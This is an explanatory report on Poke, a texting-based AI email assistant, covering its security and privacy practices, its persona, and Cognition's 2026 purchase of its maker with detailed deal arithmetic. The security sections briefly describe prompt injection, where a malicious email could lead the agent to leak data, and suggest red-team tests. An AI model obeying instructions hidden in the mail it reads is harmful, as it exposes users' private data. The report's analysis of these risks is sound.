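*Poke makes AI agents as easy as sending a text* reports that the company told TechCrunch it limits what its agents and employees can access. Google also requires developers who use Gmail data to request only the permissions they need. Such limits can keep an attack from spreading to services that a task doesn't involve. But an email assistant has to read and send email, so an attacker could still steal a lot even under the narrowest workable permissions.

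In its developer documentation, Poke promises to encrypt the stored tokens, or digital credentials, that give it access to users' other services. Encryption would protect the tokens if a thief copied the database without the decryption key, but not if an attacker tricked Poke itself, because Poke can already use the tokens.

#### Penetration tests

TechCrunch reported that Poke's maker regularly has penetration tests done, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. TechCrunch said it had not done its own security audit, and Poke's maker has not said publicly who did the tests or what they found.

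The scope of security testing matters as much as its frequency. A tester could spend a week on the login page and servers without sending Poke a malicious email. A more useful test for an agent would resemble the public competition, with many people trying to make Poke leak planted information from a test account.

#### Maximum Privacy

The Maximum Privacy setting stops employees from viewing a user's data. Yopedia describes it as on by default, and TechCrunch similarly reported that staff could see nothing unless the user chose to share logs or analytics.

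Maximum Privacy may not always have been the default. In the leaked prompts, the company promised that no other person would see a user's data unless the user had opted in to analytics. But it also told Poke to remind people who "really care about privacy" that they could switch Maximum Privacy on, which suggests it was off for at least some of them.

In either case, the setting only restricts access by people. Poke's software still has to read the mail, so an attacker who hijacks the software doesn't need an employee's account to reach it. The company also hasn't explained whether employees are technically unable to view the data or just forbidden to.

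#### SOC 2 and CASA

In the same prompts, the company said that outside auditors had certified it under SOC 2 Type II and CASA Tier II. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, such as limits on which employees can reach its servers. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically six or twelve months, according to Sensiba's *Understanding SOC 3 Reports*. Such a report is useful evidence of how carefully a company is run but weak evidence about prompt injection, because a company can control its employees' access perfectly and still run a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

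The leaked prompts directed users to a copy of the audit report on Poke's maker hosted by Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing such audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve had supplied customers with fabricated evidence and that audit firms had approved its reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer, who claimed to work for a Delve customer, said that Delve had given their company a complete public security page before any of the work was done, and that the page listed a penetration test that never took place.

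Delve denied the allegations. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the certifications.

The allegations concern the independence of the audits, which is the reason for having one, so outsiders should give the report on Poke's maker little weight unless the auditor confirms it. They don't show that the company had poor security or that its report was false, since a Delve customer could have done the work properly. Yopedia also names Vanta, a competitor of Delve, in connection with Poke's SOC 2 audit. Poke's maker may have switched suppliers or had a second audit, but it hasn't explained this publicly.

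CASA (Cloud Application Security Assessment) is a security review for apps that handle sensitive data, including Gmail messages. It checks for known kinds of weakness in ordinary software, such as faulty login systems. Like SOC 2, it was not designed to test whether a language model can recognise a malicious instruction. Google's separate rules for apps that use Gmail may protect users more directly, because they strictly limit when an app's staff can read messages and when the developer can share data with others.

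### Who can read the messages?

The company behind Poke can read the messages users send to Poke on any channel, even one with end-to-end encryption. That encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices unlock a message, but here the recipient is a company's server, which has to unlock the message to answer it.

The channel determines who else could read the text on the way.

| Channel | Who else could read a message before it reaches Poke |
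|---|---|
| SMS | Phone carriers, because SMS has no end-to-end encryption |
| Telegram | Telegram, because chats with bots have no end-to-end encryption |
| iMessage through Linq | Linq, which ran the phone line at the receiving end |
| Apple's Messages for Business | Apple, which decrypts messages on its servers and passes them on |
| WhatsApp | Meta, which runs the business interface where the encryption ends |

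These companies may have rules against looking, and the table shows only what their systems make possible. All these channels except SMS encrypt messages as they travel, which protects users from someone spying on a café's Wi-Fi.

Poke then sends the text of a user's mail to a language model, often one that another company runs, so that company's servers process it too. Yopedia describes Poke as dodging questions about which model it uses, so users can't find out by asking Poke which AI lab processed their mail.

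*Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a 2025 post on a cryptography blog, raises the broader concern that assistants such as Apple Intelligence sit "right in the middle of your private messages". If two friends have an encrypted chat on WhatsApp and one sends Poke a screenshot to ask what to reply, the other friend's words end up on Poke's servers too. That friend never agreed to this and may not know it happened.

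### What may the company do with the data?

The Interaction Company's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* (2025) covers people in Washington and Nevada, which have special laws on health data. It lists any health information in a user's inbox among the data the company may collect. The company could therefore collect information about an illness from a clinic's appointment email, even if the user never told Poke about it.

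The notice allows the company to use the information to run and improve its business, to customise the service and to "build and enhance consumer profiles". The company may also share the information with service providers, and with another company while negotiating a merger. Under these terms, it could have shared health data with a buyer before the sale to Cognition in July 2026, although there is no evidence that it did. It may also hand over data in response to a lawful demand, whereas a service that cannot decrypt its users' messages would have much less to hand over.

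People covered by the notice can ask to see their health data, withdraw their consent or have the data deleted. Any user can delete a Poke account in the settings, which takes up to 24 hours, according to Poke's FAQ. Copies in backups may last longer, and the company may have to keep some data for legal reasons.

### Does the friendly persona make people trust Poke too much?

Even a perfectly secure assistant could persuade people to rely on it too much. No known study examines this effect in Poke, so the evidence is limited to the company's design choices and what users say about them.

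The company clearly wants Poke to feel like a person. On its home page, it calls Poke "your new favorite contact" and says its personality "keeps things as real as a friend". In the leaked prompts, the company told the model to appear to enjoy talking to the user, to be comfortable being called "he" or "she" but not "it", and to call paying users "members", never "customers". Apple now requires Poke to identify itself as an AI, but people can still grow fond of it when they know it is a machine.

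Some users have clearly become attached to Poke. One testimonial on the home page comes from someone whose new tattoo honours the companies that changed them the previous year, including Poke. The user credits Poke with introducing them to "vibecoding", or programming by telling an AI what to build, so they may be attached to Poke more for what it helped them do than for its jokes. The company chose these testimonials, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

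In another testimonial, Geoffrey Litt writes, "I literally never look at my email inbox anymore", because Poke and a second assistant tell him about anything important. This is how the service is meant to work, and it saves him time. But someone who never opens their inbox is unlikely to notice if Poke misses an important message or sends a strange one.

Persuasion is a concern because Poke reads users' email and also sells them a subscription. Users who want a paid plan are told to "just ask Poke to help you upgrade". There is no evidence that Poke uses personal information to push people into upgrading.

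In Poke's defense, a likeable assistant is a more useful one. Von Hagen says Poke's personality made testers want its help beyond email, and people get nothing from an assistant they find too tiresome to use. Poke's short texts also make it easier to supervise, since people are more likely to read them than a long report. The company wasn't simply trying to flatter people into staying, since it told the model never to be sycophantic.

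This is a good defence of the warmth and the jokes, but it doesn't justify hiding which model read someone's mail or which part of the system made a mistake. Poke could be just as funny while disclosing both. The company could also test whether the persona makes users careless by giving half of a set of volunteers a plainer version of Poke, putting the same deliberate errors in everyone's drafts, and counting how many errors each half approves.

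## Why did Cognition buy the company, and what was the round worth in the end?

Cognition bought Poke's maker for the way Poke deals with people and the team that built it. The price was in the "low nine figures", which means at least $100 million and probably less than April's $300 million valuation. Under the usual share terms, the sale would have returned the April investors' $10 million and nothing more. But if Cognition paid in its own shares, their $10 million could have grown to nearly $28 million on paper by December.

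### Cognition and Devin

Cognition announced the purchase on 23 July 2026 in a blog post titled "Welcoming The Interaction Company". Cognition's main product is Devin, an AI agent that does the work of a software engineer. It plans a task, writes and tests the code, and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that other engineers can review.

Devin came out in early 2024, and its customers include Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army, according to Anthropic, whose Claude models Cognition has used in Devin. Scott Wu is Cognition's chief executive and Walden Yan its chief product officer.

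Cognition was already far larger than Poke's maker and was growing very quickly. The table combines Cognition's announcements with the May figures from *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* (Rojas, 2026). Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Round in 2026 | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
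| May | $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million | 53 |
| December | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | 56 |

Dina (2026) pointed out in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* that investors paid about the same for each dollar of Cognition's revenue in September as in May. They paid only slightly more in December, so nearly all of the rise in the company's valuation came from higher revenue.

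### Why did a coding company want a texting assistant?

Malhotra argues that Cognition lacked an agent people enjoyed talking to. Its three founders had all won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and their product was good at code but had no personality. He thinks it was quicker for them to buy a team that had solved this problem than to solve it themselves.

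That is his interpretation, but von Hagen has named a more specific use. He wants Poke to coordinate several Devin sessions and carry memory from one to the next. Suppose an engineer texts Poke that the payment page has stopped working on Android phones. Poke might remember that Devin fixed a similar fault in the iPhone app a week earlier. It could start one session to look for the cause and another to write tests, then text the engineer when there was a fix to approve. Poke already hands jobs to agents that the user never sees, so Devin could become another of them.

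Malhotra overstates how much Devin needed this. He writes that Devin could handle only one pull request at a time and that Cognition had released nothing to give it memory across sessions. But before the purchase, Cognition had announced that Devin could split a large task among a team of "managed Devins" working in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. Devin could also repeat a task on a schedule and pick up where the last run stopped.

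Cognition could therefore run several Devins at once without Poke, but Poke could give people an easier way to direct them. Poke's memory is also broader because it covers a person's preferences and past requests, while Devin's scheduled sessions only needed memory of the previous run of the same task.

The two companies had similar views on language models. Cognition describes itself as an "independent agent lab" that can combine models from different providers with its own, and von Hagen had called the same freedom one of Poke's main strengths. Cognition had also been working to lower the cost of running models, Poke's biggest weakness. In June it announced a version of Devin that it said performed as well as the best models at 60% lower cost, and on 8 July it released SWE-1.7, a model it promoted as cheap for its ability.

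If Poke could save as much, its monthly bill would fall from about $1 million, at an assumed 3 cents per message, to $400,000. But Cognition was describing savings on coding, and Poke may have less to save on models that sort email and chat.

#### How the deal compares with Windsurf

A year earlier, in July 2025, Cognition had bought Windsurf, which made a code editor with built-in AI. Cognition told its staff that Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue, more than 350 business customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users. The price was never disclosed, but Malhotra cites an estimate of about $250 million, roughly three times Windsurf's annual recurring revenue.

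Malhotra reports that Poke's maker said it had struggled to make any revenue. At the same multiple, it would have needed $50 million in annual revenue to justify a price of $150 million, so Cognition was clearly paying for something else. If that was mainly the team, the price comes to $15 million for each of the ten people the company employed in April.

Cognition could afford the purchase. The $150 million price was about 0.6% of its $26 billion valuation as of May 2026. Malhotra compares the price with an earlier valuation of $10.2 billion, from September 2025.

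### What has happened to Poke since July?

Von Hagen and his team joined Cognition and continue to run Poke. Malhotra reports that the plan was to keep the service available, including on Apple's platform, and change nothing through the end of 2026. Poke is to start using SWE-1.7 for some tasks in 2027.

Cognition appears to have kept to this. In early December Poke was still running, with its own website and help pages. But Cognition has said little about it. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), which announced the September round, doesn't mention Poke, and neither does the company's December announcement.

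In the December post, Cognition (2026) set itself two priorities, both aimed at businesses: building agents that work as "a team of coworkers" and securing the world's software. The post does not discuss helping people with their own email, reminders and to-do lists, which Malhotra says are Poke's most common uses.

#### Did Poke's team work on Devin Bots?

Between the September and December rounds, Cognition launched Devin Bots, which it calls its fastest-growing product. A Devin Bot takes charge of an area of a company's software and keeps working on it without waiting for new tasks. Some keep an Android app up to date with its iPhone version, and others write a fix for each bug report.

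Devin Bots, like Poke, act before anyone asks. Poke's team would have been an obvious choice to help build them, but there is no public evidence that it did. The resemblance is only weak evidence of the team's involvement, because Cognition was already moving in this direction. Devin could schedule its own sessions before the purchase. By 8 September, less than seven weeks after the sale, it could also start work in response to events in Slack or GitHub, which left Poke's team little time to have shaped that feature.

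#### What can Poke's users expect after 2026?

Cognition has made no known public commitment to Poke's users for 2027 apart from the plan to use SWE-1.7. Users have no assurance that the free plan will continue, that prices will stay the same or that Cognition will keep their email data separate from its other products.

Malhotra sees a warning in Cognition's purchase of Windsurf. As with Poke, Cognition said the team would carry on as before, but within three weeks it had laid off 30 people and offered buyouts to the roughly 200 who remained. He admits the cases differ, because another company had already hired away part of Windsurf's team, whereas Poke's founders came with their product. Cognition still used the Windsurf name in April 2026, nine months after the purchase, when it announced "Devin in Windsurf".

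Cognition is unlikely to close Poke for lack of money. Even spending $1 million a month on it would come to $12 million a year, or 0.4% of the $3 billion Cognition raised in December. The greater risk is that Cognition moves Poke's small team to Devin, where each improvement can bring in far more revenue, and leaves nobody to maintain the texting assistant.

### How far below $300 million was the price?

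Von Hagen confirmed that the price was in the low nine figures, according to Malhotra. Most people would take that to mean between $100 million and $200 million, though some might stretch it to $300 million. The sale price was therefore probably below the April valuation, but the exact figure is unknown.

The shareholders may also have received less than the full amount. When a buyer mainly wants the team, it often sets aside part of the price for founders and employees who stay for several years. That money is closer to pay, and investors don't get any of it. Neither company has said whether this deal included money set aside this way.

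### Who would have been paid first?

The April investors did not necessarily lose money if the company sold for less than $300 million. Startup investors usually have a liquidation preference, which is a right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or closes down.

The most common version is "1x non-participating". "1x" means that investors can take back the amount they invested. "Non-participating" means that they can either take this refund or convert their shares into ordinary ones and receive a percentage of the sale price, but not both, so they choose whichever pays more.

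The terms of Poke's rounds are private, so the following example rests on assumptions.

- Both groups of investors had 1x non-participating preferences.
- The seed investors paid $15 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million, for 15% of the company.
- The April investors paid $10 million for a thirtieth of the company, which left the seed investors with 14.5%.
- The company issued no other shares and had no debts, and shareholders received the whole price in cash.

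If Cognition paid $150 million, the April investors' one-thirtieth stake would be worth $5 million as common stock, so they would take back their $10 million instead of converting. That would leave $140 million for everyone else.

The seed investors then choose between taking their $15 million refund and converting their shares. Excluding the April investors' shares, they hold 15% of the company, as they did before April, so converting gives them 15% of $140 million, or $21 million. That is more than the refund, so they convert. The other $119 million goes to the remaining shareholders, mainly the founders and employees.

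| Sale price | April investors | Seed investors | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| $150 million | $10 million | $21 million | $119 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $28.5 million | $161.5 million |
| $300 million | $10 million | $43.5 million | $246.5 million |
| $600 million | $20 million | $87 million | $493 million |

The April investors own a thirtieth of the company, which is worth $10 million at a sale price of $300 million. They get $10 million at any price up to that and make a profit only above it. The seed investors make a profit at any price above $110 million. At $150 million they would have got back 1.4 times their money in less than a year, and at $200 million 1.9 times.

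At a sale price of $150 million, the preference is worth $5 million to the April investors, who would otherwise lose half their investment. Most of that $5 million would come from the other shareholders, who would receive $119 million instead of $123.25 million. The seed investors would give up the remaining $750,000.

#### What if the terms were different?

If the $100 million seed valuation did not include the new money, the seed investors owned only about 13% before April. They would then get roughly $18 million from a $150 million sale and $25 million from a $200 million one. The April investors' result would stay the same.

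The April investors could have negotiated better terms. With a 2x preference, they would have received $20 million from a $150 million sale. With a participating preference, they would have taken back their $10 million plus a thirtieth of the remaining $140 million, about $14.7 million in total. Such terms are less common at startups that can choose their investors, but an investor paying three times the seed price might have asked for them.

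If the April investors used a SAFE instead of buying shares, it probably made little difference to their payout. In a sale, a standard SAFE gives the holder the greater of a refund or the value of the shares, much like a 1x non-participating preference.

Money set aside for staff would matter more. If $40 million of a $150 million price went to keeping the team, shareholders would get only $110 million. The April investors would still get $10 million, but the seed investors would get only the $15 million they had paid.

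### Did Cognition pay in cash or in shares?

It is unknown whether Cognition paid in cash, its own shares or both. Malhotra writes that everything beyond the rough price stayed private. Cognition had raised $1 billion in May and could easily have paid cash. But fast-growing private companies often pay partly in shares, which saves cash and gives the people who join a reason to stay.

The answer makes a large difference because Cognition's shares rose sharply after the deal. If Cognition paid entirely in shares, priced at its May valuation of $26 billion, those shares would have risen by less than the valuation itself, which tripled to $78 billion by December partly because new investors added cash.

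The $48 billion valuation in September included about $2 billion of new money, so the existing shares were worth $46 billion, or 1.77 times their value in May. The $78 billion valuation in December included about $3 billion of new money, so the shares that had been worth $48 billion in September were now worth $75 billion, or 1.56 times as much. Multiplying the two increases shows that shares held since May were worth about 2.8 times as much by December.

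This calculation treats all three valuations as post-money, which Cognition's announcements do not specify. The assumption is reasonable for December, because Dina (2026), in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*, had reported talks at $75 billion two weeks earlier, and adding about $3 billion gives $78 billion. If all three valuations were pre-money, the result would still be about 2.8.

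The table shows what a $150 million sale would have been worth under these assumptions.

| | Value at the sale in July | Value in December |
|---|---|---|
| April investors | $10 million | about $28 million |
| Seed investors | $21 million | about $58 million |
| Other shareholders | $119 million | about $329 million |
| Total | $150 million | about $415 million |

An all-share deal at any price above about $109 million would have been worth more than $300 million by December. That would have been a good result for the April investors. For their original stake to be worth as much, an independent Poke would have needed a valuation of about $830 million. But the gain came from Devin's revenue, not Poke's, so it would not show that the April valuation was right.

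The real gain could have been much smaller. Cognition's revenue was rising quickly between May and July, so it may have valued its shares at more than the May price. At a valuation of $37 billion, halfway between the May and September valuations, the shares would have been worth only 1.9 times as much by December.

Poke's shareholders may also have received ordinary shares, which are usually worth less than preferred ones, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. The shares' value in December depended on Cognition's continued growth, which some people doubted. In November the technology critic Ed Zitron asked why Cognition needed the $5 billion it was reportedly seeking.

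### Who was on both sides of the deal?

Wu and Yan were angel investors in Poke's maker before their company, Cognition, bought it. A higher price would benefit them as shareholders in the startup but hurt them as Cognition's founders.

Wu and Yan almost certainly had a much stronger interest in a low price. An angel who put $100,000 into the seed round at a $100 million valuation would have owned about 0.1% of the company and received $140,000 from a $150 million sale. That is trivial compared with a founder's stake in a company worth $26 billion. The amounts Wu and Yan invested are not public, but their holdings in Poke's maker are unlikely to have led them to overpay.

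General Catalyst had more at stake. It had led the seed round and may have invested again in April. In September Cognition named General Catalyst as an existing investor, so the firm probably owned Cognition shares before Cognition bought Poke's maker. It then helped lead the December round.

An investor in both companies has less reason to fight over the price, since it gains on one side part of what it loses on the other. How much depends on the size of the two stakes. If General Catalyst owned 10% of Poke's maker and 2% of Cognition, it would still have wanted a higher price, because an extra $10 million would have brought it about $1 million as a seller and cost it $200,000 as an owner of the buyer.

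Malhotra regards these connections as an advantage because Cognition knew what it was buying and had already backed the people who ran it. That is reasonable, and there is no evidence of unfair treatment. But no rival offer is publicly known, and another company might have offered more than this one well-connected buyer agreed to pay.

### Was it a success or a rescue?

The sale can reasonably be called a success. A company founded in 2024 sold for at least $100 million, its seed investors probably made a profit, and its founders kept control of the product's day-to-day operations. Users kept their assistant and, for now, its existing terms. Poke gained an owner with far more money to spend on computing.

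Malhotra also sees the sale as a sign that stand-alone consumer assistants cost more to run than they earn. Poke had become popular but was still losing money. In April, von Hagen had spoken of building a product for a billion people. Less than four months later, he sold the company to Cognition, whose customers are mostly large organisations, probably for less than the $300 million valuation investors had just given it.

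Poke may have been able to survive without the sale. Unless each message cost close to 10 cents, the company was probably not about to run out of cash. It could probably have raised more money, since its rival Instinct reached a valuation of $2.5 billion only weeks after the sale. If Poke had been valued at even a fifth of that, or $500 million, the April investors' stake would have been worth almost $17 million.

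But Instinct's success shows only that investors were willing to fund another assistant's losses. An independent Poke would have had to keep raising money to compete with Muse and dots, whose makers could afford to lose far more.

The sale looks most like a sensible way out of a business that was popular but not yet covering its costs. It is too early to tell whether Cognition also got good value. Malhotra proposes judging the purchase at the end of 2027. He would call it a success if Poke's team has released a way to coordinate Devin sessions with lasting memory, and a failure if Poke is still a separate texting app and its founders have left. He leaves out the possibility that cheaper models make Poke profitable as a texting app. Cognition would then have bought a good consumer business without needing to connect it to Devin.
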